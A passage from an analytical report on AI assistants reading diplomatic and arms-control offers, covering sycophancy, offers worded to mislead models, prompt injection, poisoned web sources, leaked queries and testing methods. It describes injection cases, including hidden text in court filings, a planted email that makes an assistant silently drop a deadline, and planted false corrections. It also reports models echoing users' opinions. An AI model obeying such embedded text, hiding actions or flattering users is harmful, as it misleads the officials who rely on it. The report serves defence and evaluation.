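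so an answer earns more when it is more common than expected. Agreement with the user is easy to predict and therefore earns little. After training, user pressure changed 4 percent of the model's answers instead of 23 percent, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent. The method doesn't need anyone to supply correct answers, which is attractive for a field with so few. But it rewards a model for reporting what it already believes, and that belief may be wrong.

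BASIL's training methods reward a model for following Bayes' rule, with mixed results. One method cut the extra shift for the user's opinion in Llama 3.2 1B from 1.163 to 0.120, but the model, which had hardly shifted for a third person's opinion before, now shifted by 0.657. It treated the two speakers more alike partly because it now shifted toward both of their opinions.

Kwik doubts that developers can ever remove sycophancy completely, and also recommends training users, including teaching officers to avoid wording known to invite agreement. For diplomats, the most useful habit may be to give the assistant facts instead of conclusions. Instead of "I think they're stalling," which invites agreement, an official could write "Their deputy minister cancelled two meetings in October and sent a technical team to the third." These are the facts the official knows, and the assistant can use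 them to argue either side.

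## Offers written to mislead the assistant, and the risk to secrecy

A delegation can keep its own opinions out of the assistant's input, but not the counterpart's text, which the assistant has to read. Once the counterpart knows or guesses that a machine will read its offer, it can write for the machine as well as for the principal.

### Reflexive control

In the 1960s, Soviet theorists began studying how to steer an opponent's decisions. Vladimir Lefebvre, a leading figure in this work, defined reflexive control as a process in which one enemy passes to another "the reasons or bases for making decisions". The opponent still decides freely, but from premises the other side has chosen.

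*Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (Thomas, 2004) describes fake intercontinental missiles in Soviet parades. Moscow knew that foreign military attachés would report the huge warheads in detail, and it prepared more false evidence for the intelligence services that followed up. Some Russians think the United States similarly used SDI, the missile defence programme at issue in Reykjavik, to mislead Moscow into a ruinous effort to keep up.

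Reflexive control starts with the opponent's "filter", the concepts, experience and habits that separate useful information from useless information. The attacker looks for the filter's weak point. Thomas already counted computers as part of the filter. Colonel S. Leonenko, a Russian officer writing in 1995, thought computers could expose a deception by processing data quickly, or help one succeed because they lack human intuition. Major General N. I. Turko, an instructor at Russia's General Staff Academy, named arms control negotiations as one use of reflexive control.

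The evidence that reflexive control works is mostly anecdotal, and critics have called the theory pseudoscientific. But when the target is an assistant, the counterpart can often buy access to the same model and try out drafts on it, which it could never do with a foreign minister.

### Favourable wording

The least risky way to exploit an assistant is to write an offer that models summarise as more generous than it is. Suppose the counterpart writes ten versions of its missile offer, all with the same legal content, and runs each through several commercial models. In one version, the condition "given corresponding restraint" appears in a subordinate clause on the second page, and the counterpart sends that version because most of the summaries leave the condition out.

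To mislead the assistant by testing drafts on a similar model, the counterpart needs to know only roughly what kind of model the delegation uses. The delegation would see an ordinary offer with no hidden text. It could never prove intent to mislead, and there may be none, since an honest government might also test its drafts on a model to make sure they are understood correctly.

Such testing makes the published error rates for summaries too optimistic, because those rates come from texts that nobody chose for their effect on a model. If models drop a condition from 20 percent of offers on average, but from 60 percent of offers worded in a particular way, a counterpart that has found that wording can triple the error rate.

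No one seems to have measured how often planted text misleads a model reading diplomatic documents. The nearest evidence comes from *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026), which tested five models on turning industrial documents, such as safety sheets and suppliers' quotes, into structured records. In 3,000 trials, the researchers planted misleading text in the document or at the end of the prompt. A Claude Sonnet model was misled least often, in 10.7 percent of its trials. It never followed planted instructions to ignore its original ones, and it followed instructions to leave out information only 5 percent of the time. But it followed instructions to replace a true fact with a false one 45 percent of the time, and GPT-4o, a much older model, did so every time.

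Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction can mislead a model because it looks like part of the model's normal task. An arms control annex could contain a similar correction, such as a note that the missile range in the main text is out of date. But the experiment used planted statements, some of them in the prompt, which a counterpart doesn't normally control. Offers that rely only on careful wording may fool models more or less often than those statements did.

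### Hidden instructions

Prompt injection means placing text in a document so that a model reading it treats it as an instruction. This is possible because the model receives the ministry's instructions and the counterpart's document as one sequence of tokens. Training teaches the model to follow the instructions and only read the document, but this learned tendency sometimes fails.

Adversaries in court have already used hidden text to try to mislead AI systems. In July 2026 a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit hid instructions in a filing, in tiny white type, telling any AI system to agree with him. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that someone at the court noticed odd white space on the page. The court doesn't use AI to process documents, so the instructions could not have worked there. The judge sanctioned him anyway, writing that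 the integrity of a filing depends on its having no "second and hidden message". Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports that a court's own AI flagged hidden text asking for superficial scrutiny, and the lawyers responsible were fined $16,000.

To mislead the assistant, a counterpart would need to know that a model will process the file and roughly what the delegation will ask it to do. Depending on the attack, the delegation might see nothing unusual. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes giving two AI assistants an algebra quiz with five visible questions and a sixth that software could read but people couldn't see. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway. A delegation can remove most invisible text by printing the offer and scanning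 the paper, so that the model receives only what a person can see, but this wouldn't remove an instruction in a visible footnote deep in a long document.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 injection attempts on 13 models. An attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, a planted email made the assistant mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An assistant that silently dropped a condition from an offer would fail in much the same way.

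The measured rates vary widely, partly because the tests count different things.

| Test | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Share of all attempts that succeeded | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents | Share of attacked runs in which another model judged that the attack had worked | 19.6% on average |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | Chance that at least one of 15 selected attacks works | 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 9.2% for the best model from another company, 24–53% for most others |
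| The same system card, coding tasks | Scenarios broken at least once in 200 attempts | 31 of 40 for Fable 5.1, or 18 of 40 with extra safeguards |

Fable 5.1 looks very safe in one row of the table and quite vulnerable in the next. The 1.0 percent figure comes from a fixed set of attacks that people had written against other models. The coding tasks used an automated attacker that had practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. The most capable model wasn't the safest on the coding tasks either, since the attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in only 7 scenarios.

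A state preparing a doctored offer would probably fall between these two cases. It can test versions in private for months and send only the one that worked best. But it doesn't have the ministry's instructions or files, and it gets few chances to deliver the text. Dziemian and colleagues showed their attackers the preceding conversation and the exact action to aim for, so they regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

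Getting caught would also hurt the government that hid the instructions. A sincere government has little reason to hide instructions in an offer, so a principal who finds some should think it much less likely that the counterpart is serious. Anyone who wants the talks to fail therefore has a reason to plant them, including a third country or a faction within the counterpart's own government. The delegation should check who could have altered the file before it accuses anyone. The Connecticut man said his hidden text was an "audit" of the court's systems, and a government could offer the same excuse.

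### Planted public material

The counterpart can also mislead the assistant without changing the offer, by changing what the assistant finds when it looks for context. Suppose the delegation asks where "the western region" ends. If the only pages on the subject are articles in a few obscure outlets, and they all place the boundary just east of the missile bases, the assistant may report this as the usual meaning.

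The counterpart must guess what the delegation will ask, and its material works best on subjects few others have written about. The answer and its citations would look normal to the delegation. If the material entered the model through training, there might be no citation to check.

Russia appears to have tried this on a large scale. *TildeOpen LLM*, a 2026 paper on a language model whose developers filter Russian state propaganda out of its training data, summarises the evidence on a group of websites called the Pravda network. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently aimed mainly at language models. In a 2025 audit, ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims in about a third of their answers.

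More recent results depend on how much other material is available on a subject. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examined subjects with little or no mainstream coverage and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of 128 answers each. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six supported the claims, another 31 percent used them without naming their origin, and 52 percent rebutted them, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Demos also warned about false material placed on respectable-looking websites for chatbots to retrieve.

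GDI counted contested claims as well as false ones, and it chose subjects where it expected models to do badly. Those subjects may still be comparable to those in arms control, because few journalists write about the boundary of a military district or the contents of a particular depot.

A government can influence language models without trying to. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced text from state-controlled media into training data and then into models' answers. In one of their six studies, they asked GPT-5.5 about politics in 38 countries, in English and in each country's own language. They explain in Good Authority that the less free a country's media were, the more the answers in its language favoured those in power. This is one likely cause of the language effects seen with territorial disputes. A delegation that questions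 a model in the counterpart's language to learn how its officials think may partly be getting that government's public messaging.

The ministry's own negotiating record is much harder to contaminate, since the counterpart can't publish anything in it. But the counterpart can hand over papers that the ministry files there, which is another reason to label every passage with its author.

### What the questions give away

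Prompt injection threatens secrecy as well as accuracy. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for an assistant to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. Any assistant that can both read private files and send information out is exposed to this. An assistant that reads adversaries' documents should therefore have no way to send anything outside the delegation.

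The delegation's questions are secret in their own right. Over a week, officials might type the following:

- "Could we detect a violation with only two inspections a year?"
- "Draft a reply that accepts visits but doesn't mention storage."
- "How would our allies react if we gave up short notice?"

Suppose the principal would settle for two inspections and the counterpart would allow six. Both would accept any number from two to six, but a counterpart that has read the first question will offer two and wait. Thomas cites a Russian general, M. D. Ionov, who wrote that reflexive control is more likely to succeed if the enemy's original plan is known, and a counterpart that read these questions would know nearly all of the plan.

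The questions officials don't ask can be just as revealing. If a stolen log of 300 questions never mentions missiles in storage, the counterpart learns that the delegation hasn't noticed that gap in the proposal, and will avoid drawing attention to it. The log may also contain secrets, because retrieval copies passages from the ministry's cables into the model's input.

With a commercial service, all this text goes to the vendor's computers. A contract can forbid the vendor from keeping the text or training on it, but the vendor's systems still have to process it. A dishonest employee, a hacker or the vendor's government might get access. For a small state, that government may be an ally with its own interest in the talks, or even the other side in them.

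A delegation that relies on a foreign vendor can also lose access to its assistant. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archived notice. The company said it was working to restore access. A delegation using either model in the middle of a negotiating round would have had to switch assistants or work without one.

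The ministry can instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, ideally on a classified network with no internet connection. Then no vendor can see the questions or withdraw the service, and the assistant can't retrieve web pages planted to mislead it. But the counterpart's offer still has to enter the network, along with any instructions hidden in it, and the model may have been trained on planted material before the ministry installed it. A counterpart that knows which model the ministry uses can also download it and test misleading offers on it without limit, unseen by any vendor.

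Ministries divide their secrets so that one careless or disloyal official can't reveal everything. An assistant on a classified network undoes this if it searches all the files for everyone, so it should retrieve only what the person asking is cleared to read. Its answers will then differ between officials, and a junior analyst may get a confidently worded comparison that omits a crucial cable.

### When everyone uses the same model

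Suppose three allied delegations each ask an assistant to read the invented offer, and each assistant has a 20 percent chance of missing the word "new". If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³). If they use the same model and it fails in the same way for each, all three will miss it 20 percent of the time. The allies will probably also take their agreement as confirmation, even though all three readings came from the same model.

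Ionov thought a coalition was a far more complex target for reflexive control than a single state, and noted how sharply states differ in their thinking. If coalition members shared an assistant, they would lose some of the protection these differences provide. Using models from different vendors would restore part of it, but the models' weaknesses overlap. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that transferred between several families of models and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. This may exaggerate the overlap, because participants could adapt an attack from one model to another. Also, 95 of the successful attacks on a Qwen model did not work on any closed model. The study tested deliberate attacks, so it provides little evidence of how often models make the same mistake when nobody is trying to mislead them.

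However, it could help if both sides used the same model. If Reagan's and Gorbachev's advisers had each asked it to list the unclear terms in the Soviet draft, both lists would probably have included "laboratory", and someone might have asked what it meant. The counterpart could also check its own draft this way and fix the wording before sending it. The two delegations could even run a shared draft through one model, since both sides already have the text.

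This works only for ambiguities the model finds. If it misses the storage question for both sides, they may sign in good faith and quarrel two years later, when a satellite photographs crates arriving at a depot. The two sides may also get different readings from the same model, because each would ask in its own language and include its own files and suspicions in the prompt.

### Human readers are vulnerable too

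The assistant should be compared with the people who already read proposals for the delegation, since they can also be deceived or leak secrets. The attachés who reported the fake missiles were human, and governments have long bribed translators, bugged embassies and stolen cables. A model has no debts or love affairs for an agent to exploit.

| Risk | Older form | What the assistant changes |
|---|---|---|
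| Favourable wording | Writing for the aide who will draft the summary | The counterpart can test every draft on a copy of the reader |
| Hidden instructions | Bribing or blackmailing a translator | The offer itself carries the instruction, and people may be unable to see it |
| Planted material | False stories in newspapers, fake missiles | Millions of articles are cheap to produce |
| Leaked questions | Bugged rooms, stolen notes | One searchable log holds the whole delegation's doubts |
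| Coinciding errors | Allies relying on one translation or intelligence report | Many more governments can share the same mistake |

Two of these changes seem new in kind. An adversary can now rehearse a deception on an exact copy of the model that will read it, and a treaty draft can contain instructions that the model interpreting it may follow. The others are mainly changes of scale, though scale matters a good deal when a small mission has no other source to check the model's interpretation against.

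A misled model is in some ways easier to detect than a bribed translator. A delegation can give the same offer to a second model, or to the same one without the covering letter, and compare the answers, whereas a bribed translator will keep giving the same false account. Hidden instructions also remain in the file, where anyone who looks can find them years later.

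## How negotiators rely on the assistant's reading

An assistant's reading of an offer affects the talks only through the people who use it. An analyst reads the output, decides how much of it to check, and copies some of it into a cable. A ministry official cuts the cable down to a page, and the principal reads it and decides. At each step, someone can miss a mistake or drop an important warning.

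Suppose an offer contains a serious trap. As an invented example, say the assistant spots it 90 percent of the time, the analyst keeps the warning in the cable 80 percent of the time, and the principal acts on the warning half the time. The warning then changes the decision in only 36 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). An assistant that caught every trap would raise this to 40 percent. With the original assistant, a principal who acted on 80 percent of warnings would raise it to about 58 percent.

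### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. It can lead an analyst to act on wrong advice, for example by copying "three inspections" from a bad summary, or to overlook a problem, such as missiles in storage, because the assistant didn't list it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the system is reliable.

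Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both tendencies among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds, the experimenters then gave them advice that they said came from an AI or a human analyst, and participants could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after the AI's advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

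Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, since some people replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The survey also dates from 2022, when few participants could have used a modern chatbot.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 percent of all trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 percent. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, but this description made little difference to the comparison group.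 That is some reason to give analysts the assistant's test results. West Point's training may explain the difference between the groups, but the study can't prove it.

The paper probably overstates how often people rejected correct advice. By its count, both groups did so in about 45 percent of trials, which makes ignoring good advice look far more common than following bad advice. But the 516 cadet trials are almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received advice from an AI, so they seem to include trials in which cadets already had the right answer and kept it. Still, rejecting sound advice can be disastrous. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting, according to Kahn and colleagues, their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

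### Answers that people could have checked

Identifying aircraft is very different from interpreting a document. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

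In their first experiment at the Wharton business school, Shaw and Nave had 359 people solve seven puzzles, some alone and some with access to a chatbot. They had rigged the chatbot to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, its answer correct | 71.0% |
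| Chatbot available, its answer wrong | 31.5% |

In a study by Shaw and Nave, people consulted a chatbot on just over half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer they followed it about 80 percent of the time. Access to the chatbot raised their average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender".

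The 80 percent figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to reach on their own. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reported that users rely on an AI's judgement "even when they know it's wrong", but the experiments show only that users could have worked out that it was wrong. The same article found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect their users' judgement.

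In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for people who got neither payment nor feedback. A delegation already has strong reasons to be right, but it rarely finds out quickly whether it read a proposal correctly.

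That lack of feedback may matter a great deal. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people answer questions about science and logic, then discuss five of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for the correct answer with some participants and for the wrong one with others. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 percent. An analyst who has worked with an assistant for a year without learning which of its readings were right may therefore have little basis for trusting it.

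Access to an AI also makes people less willing to leave a question open. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. In the first experiment, people declined 36 percent of the time without AI and 6 percent with it. In a replication, the figures were 44 and 3 percent.

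The researchers had chosen questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In a later experiment, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 percent while raising average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100. When the researchers rewarded correct answers, penalised wrong ones and reminded people of this before every question, people with AI still declined to answer only 8 percent of the time.

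"Not stated" is the right answer to most questions about what the invented offer covers. An analyst who would have written that the boundary of "the western region" is unclear may instead write down the assistant's guess. However, film trivia questions are a poor substitute for questions about a missile boundary. An assistant that itself answered "not stated" also might not have this effect, though nobody seems to have tested that.

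### What humanitarian negotiators wanted

The interviews with aid workers who negotiate in conflict zones led to a follow-up study in which negotiators tried the technology themselves. Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do*, gave 18 negotiators twenty minutes to prepare a real, anonymised case with ChatGPT. The negotiators then prepared another case with a purpose-built tool running GPT-4o. The tool sorted the case into points of agreement and dispute, and showed possible compromises on a scale between the two sides' limits. It could also list the risks of each compromise, and the negotiators could edit much of what it produced.

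The negotiators liked the summaries and the range of options, and wanted the AI to ask them questions, such as which compromises they could accept. They did not want it to choose a strategy. One objected to ChatGPT's advice to "prioritize" some things and "avoid" others, saying "that's up to me to decide", because the right amount of risk depends on how many lives are at stake. They also refused to hand over responsibility, with another saying, "We can't blame the tool if something goes wrong."

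The negotiators were fairly relaxed about factual errors because they already check information with colleagues and people on the ground. One worried less about a disputed fact than about both sides wrongly believing they agreed on it. That worry makes sense in arms control too, since a dispute over what "visits" means is much easier to handle before anyone signs. The negotiators also found that ChatGPT sounded confident and didn't point out missing information. Ten of them pasted in a whole case file and hoped for a result in one go.

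The study recorded what negotiators thought of the tools but not whether they caught mistakes. Everyone used ChatGPT first, so practice may have made the second tool seem better. The negotiators' confidence in their own checking could be justified, since they know their field far better than Shaw and Nave's participants knew logic puzzles. But several feared that novices would trust the AI too much. Ma and colleagues say more research is needed to determine whether negotiators avoid overreliance.

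### Working arrangements

These findings suggest several ways for a delegation to organise its work. Most are cheap, but few have good evidence behind them.

| Arrangement | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads the original and writes down an interpretation before seeing the assistant's | Keeps a record of what they thought unaided | Participants answered first in the aircraft and science experiments, but no comparison group saw the advice first |
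| The assistant lists possible readings before ranking them | Makes it harder for one fluent answer to close the question | Humanitarian negotiators preferred options, but nobody measured accuracy |
| The principal's view stays out of the prompt | Prevents the assistant from echoing it | Tested on models, not in delegations |
| A second analyst argues the opposite case | Brings out evidence the first analyst left out | Only proposed for this use |
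| Every claim points to a passage | Lets a reader check it quickly | Tested on factual questions, not on offers |
| Ambiguities become questions to the counterpart | Only the counterpart can explain what it meant | Long-standing diplomatic practice, but untested with an assistant |

Reading the original first is not enough. In the study by Jones and colleagues, the participants had all committed to an answer, and an unhelpful chatbot still changed many of their minds. The written interpretation is useful mainly because a colleague can compare it with the final cable and ask why the analyst changed their interpretation. According to a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, the designs that work best against automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments on such measures,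 and others on disclaimers and expressions of uncertainty, but these experiments involved tasks like choosing food or looking up medical information.

The second analyst should start from the offer rather than from the first analyst's conversation with the assistant. If the assistant can write equally convincing memos arguing that the offer is serious and that it is a bluff, the delegation learns that a convincing memo is weak evidence for either reading. Jones and colleagues found only limited signs that advisers were more persuasive when they argued for the truth.

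References to passages help only if somebody reads the passages. According to the review that Kahn and colleagues cite, explanations can also increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too hard to follow. This is another reason to attach short quotations to claims instead of a page of reasoning.

A delegation that asks its counterpart "Does 'deploy' include missiles in storage?" reveals that it has noticed the gap, and the answer may be no. Asking is still usually better than finding out after signing, but it protects the delegation only if the delegation is prepared to act on the reply. Before the Leap Day deal, American negotiators asked North Korea for clearer wording, failed to get it and went ahead.

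A mission of five diplomats can't put a second analyst on every paper, but it could ask its capital or an ally to supply the opposing case.

### Whether an assistant would have helped at Geneva

In February 2026, American envoys took Iran's stock of research reactor fuel as proof of bad faith. An assistant with access to the International Atomic Energy Agency's public reports could have corrected their mistakes about the fuel in minutes. It could also have warned that the proposed level of enrichment was high. A useful reading would have ended with questions for the Iranian side about inspections and the order of the steps.

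The envoys would have had to ask, though, and to word the question neutrally. A question like "Why is Iran hoarding reactor fuel?" invites a list of sinister reasons. A delegation could have software check every technical claim in a draft briefing, so that nobody has to think of asking, but somebody still has to read the corrections. Human experts could have supplied the same facts, but an envoy with no expert in the room can consult the assistant during a break in the talks.

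A better reading of the proposal might not have affected the decision. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* argues that American intelligence agencies did their job before the war and that Trump overruled them. In early February the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued that force could quickly shatter Iran's military and might bring down its government. The CIA director reportedly called regime change "farcical", and the secretary of state dismissed it more crudely. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff described the operational risks without making a recommendation. Trump went to war anyway. The article calls this "permission capture", in which sound intelligence loses influence because a leader prefers advisers who make action seem easy.

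A more forgiving explanation is that Trump made a judgement about a disputed situation and it turned out badly. Just Security rejects this because most of the senior officials dismissed regime change so bluntly. Its argument relies on press accounts of private meetings, and the warnings it describes were about the war, not the terms Iran offered in Geneva. Those warnings are good evidence that Trump was willing to discount advice, but they don't show that anyone gave him a better reading of the proposal.

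The World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* describes an experiment by the researcher Alex de Waal. After the war began, he asked Claude for a memo to the president on the risks of attacking, using only material public by February 26. In about four minutes, Claude produced a memo that put the chance of rapid political collapse in Iran at 10 to 15 percent and the chance of a prolonged regional war at 40 to 50 percent. It also predicted that Iran would quickly close the Strait of Hormuz. De Waal checked that the sources met the cutoff, but he already knew how the war had started, and his prompt specified an attack that began by killing Iran's supreme leader. Even if the memo was as good as it looks, Trump's own advisers had reportedly already given him much the same doubts about collapse.

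Just Security proposes that Congress require a record of the agencies' assessments before any use of force, including their confidence and any dissent. It also proposes that Congress protect officials who complain that someone has suppressed their analysis. It concedes that these measures would not stop a determined president. A delegation could keep a similar record by saving its first reading of each offer, with the assistant's output and any objections, before the principal decides. If the principal then rejects the offer because of the reactor fuel, the record will show whether anyone had told the principal how much fuel there was.

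## Testing an assistant before it is used in talks

Very little published research would help a ministry judge how well an assistant interprets offers. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026, nearly all of them papers on AI or neighbouring fields, and found 12 evaluations of AI in statecraft. Five dealt with real foreign policy, such as the 2024 wargame study by Rivera and colleagues, and seven used stand-ins such as the board game Diplomacy. None of the 12 appears to test whether a model has understood a counterpart's offer. Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that governments may have run such tests in secret.

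Secrecy partly explains the gap, since records of real negotiations would make the best test material and states are least willing to release them. The right answers are also hard to establish, because governments hide what they want and sometimes lie about it, and nobody can observe what would have happened if a leader had answered differently.

Even a detailed record may not settle what an offer meant. In his 1963 letter about the test ban talks, Dean recalled that Kuznetsov read him a memorandum from Khrushchev, in English, about "invitational" inspections. Dean thought the language "sounded so hedged it wasn't clear" whether inspectors would have a firm right to visit. If a tester asks an assistant whether Moscow was offering such a right, "unclear" is probably the best answer based on Dean's letter, but Kuznetsov might have considered that answer wrong.

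Pozniak and Sania propose testing a model on small, well-defined tasks rather than asking whether it is good at foreign policy. For each task, researchers would write a "task card" that sets out the material, the model's job, the human's job and the scoring. The card would also identify which answers a tester can check directly, which need expert judgement and which the test can't resolve. For the invented missile offer, a card might ask the assistant to quote every condition on the freeze. A tester could check the response against an answer key with two entries, "for the duration of the talks" and "given corresponding restraint", but would have no key for whether the offer is serious.

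The table lists eight tests a ministry could build along these lines. Researchers have run most of them on other material, but none on arms control offers.

| Test | What the assistant gets | What the tester varies | What the tester scores | Where something similar has been run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive replay | The file a past delegation had | Nothing | Agreement with records opened later | Forecasting questions |
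| Author swap | An offer | The state named as its author | Changed verdicts | Policy statements and arguments |
| Changed prior | An offer and a question | The principal's stated opinion | Change in the assistant's probability | Forecasts of how conversations end, moral judgements |
| One-clause pairs | Two nearly identical offers | A single clause | Whether the reading changes in the right place | Nothing very close |
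| Translation | The original text | Who translates it | Errors found by bilingual experts | News, speech, fiction |
| Hostile documents | An offer or annex | Whether it contains a trap | Whether the trap changes the answer | Emails, industrial documents, coding tasks |
| Role-played talks | Messages from a player | The player's secret intention | Accuracy of the probabilities | Board games, simulated crises |
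| People and model | Any of the above | Who does the reading | The same score for each | Over a hundred experiments in other fields |

### Replaying old talks

In an archive replay, the assistant gets only the cables, drafts and public statements that a delegation had on a particular day. The tester asks what the other side's offer commits it to and what remains unclear, then compares the answers with records released later, ideally by both governments. For the test ban talks, the file could end on the day Khrushchev's letter arrived in December 1962. In a good answer, the assistant would point out that the two or three inspections in his letter don't match the eight to ten in the American account of the November meeting, and suggest asking where he got his number.

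Contamination is a problem because a current model's training data almost certainly includes accounts of the test ban talks. The model may identify the misunderstanding from those accounts instead of from the file.

Telling a model to forget later events doesn't work very well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions. The answers to 201 of these became public before any model's training data ended, and the answers to the other 276 became public after every model's training data had ended. The models did much better on the first group. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed about 48 percent of this advantage overall, but only 33 percent on politics and geopolitics. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned later events, so a tester who read it would have found almost nothing wrong.

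Search tools can let in later information too. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) warns that later material gets past date filters because the dates attached to web pages are unreliable. A replay should therefore run offline and use a closed folder.

Another approach is to use a model trained only on older text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained one on text from before 1913 for *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), and compiled 2,344 historical events to check, among other things, that it had learned nothing about later events. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a conversational model trained on English text published before 1930. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists other models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, or one for each year from 1999 to 2024. A ministry could test a model with a 2011 cutoff on the Leap Day deal, because the training text would not include the outcome.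 But none of these cutoffs falls between 1947 and 1998, the period of the test ban talks and Reykjavik. These models are also far smaller than the one a ministry would use, so their results would provide little evidence of how that model would perform.

Changing the cases is more practical than changing the model, and a ministry has three ways to do it.

Newly declassified or still secret files are useful for testing because a document that was secret when training ended can't have been in the training data. Governments have an advantage over academic researchers here, since their closed archives are full of unseen cases. The outcome of the talks may still be famous, so the test should ask questions whose answers appear only in the secret papers, such as "Which clause did their lawyer object to in March?" rather than "Did the talks succeed?" Developers may train new models on the papers once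 they are public. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a test built from newly published text, has the same problem and regularly needs fresh material.

Replacing the names of countries isn't enough to disguise a test case. In *TradeVerse*, Banerjee and Dasgupta (2026) masked every country in records of World Trade Organization disputes. Six models could still name the responding country 81 to 93 percent of the time, apparently from the substance of the dispute. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so guessing the country in a nuclear case should be easier still. But recognising a country doesn't mean remembering what it did next. When the models had to write that country's final statement, they produced fluent diplomatic prose with little of the real statement's specific content.

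Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SocietyBench*, disguised five recent events more thoroughly, including a conflict between the United States and Iran. They replaced every name, shifted all the dates by up to 180 days and accepted a disguise only when none of three other models could confidently name the event. Restoring the real names and dates improved the tested models' probability scores by only 1 point out of 100 on average, so memory may not have been helping much. Disguise can also ruin an arms control case. "Denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula" is ambiguous because of a particular 1992 declaration and particular American forces, and a version set on an imaginary peninsula would lose the ambiguity or have to explain it.

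Testers can invent new offers for the assistant to interpret, which it can't have memorized. The nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues is a reasonable example of how to write such cases. One specialist drafted each scenario from the academic literature, another reviewed it and a third person checked it. But a real counterpart may set traps that the people who wrote the test didn't think of.

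Whichever kind of case the ministry uses, it should also ask the assistant the questions without giving it the file. If the assistant still gets most of them right, either the case is contaminated or the questions are too easy to guess.

### Swapping the author

For the author swap, the tester runs the same offer under the adversary's name, under an ally's name and with no name. The tester needs the unnamed version to tell whether the assistant marks down the adversary's offers or marks up the ally's. *The human-authorship halo*, the study of literary passages, used a similar design with correct labels, swapped labels and no labels. Its 17,596 responses were enough to measure the effect of swapping labels to within about two percentage points.

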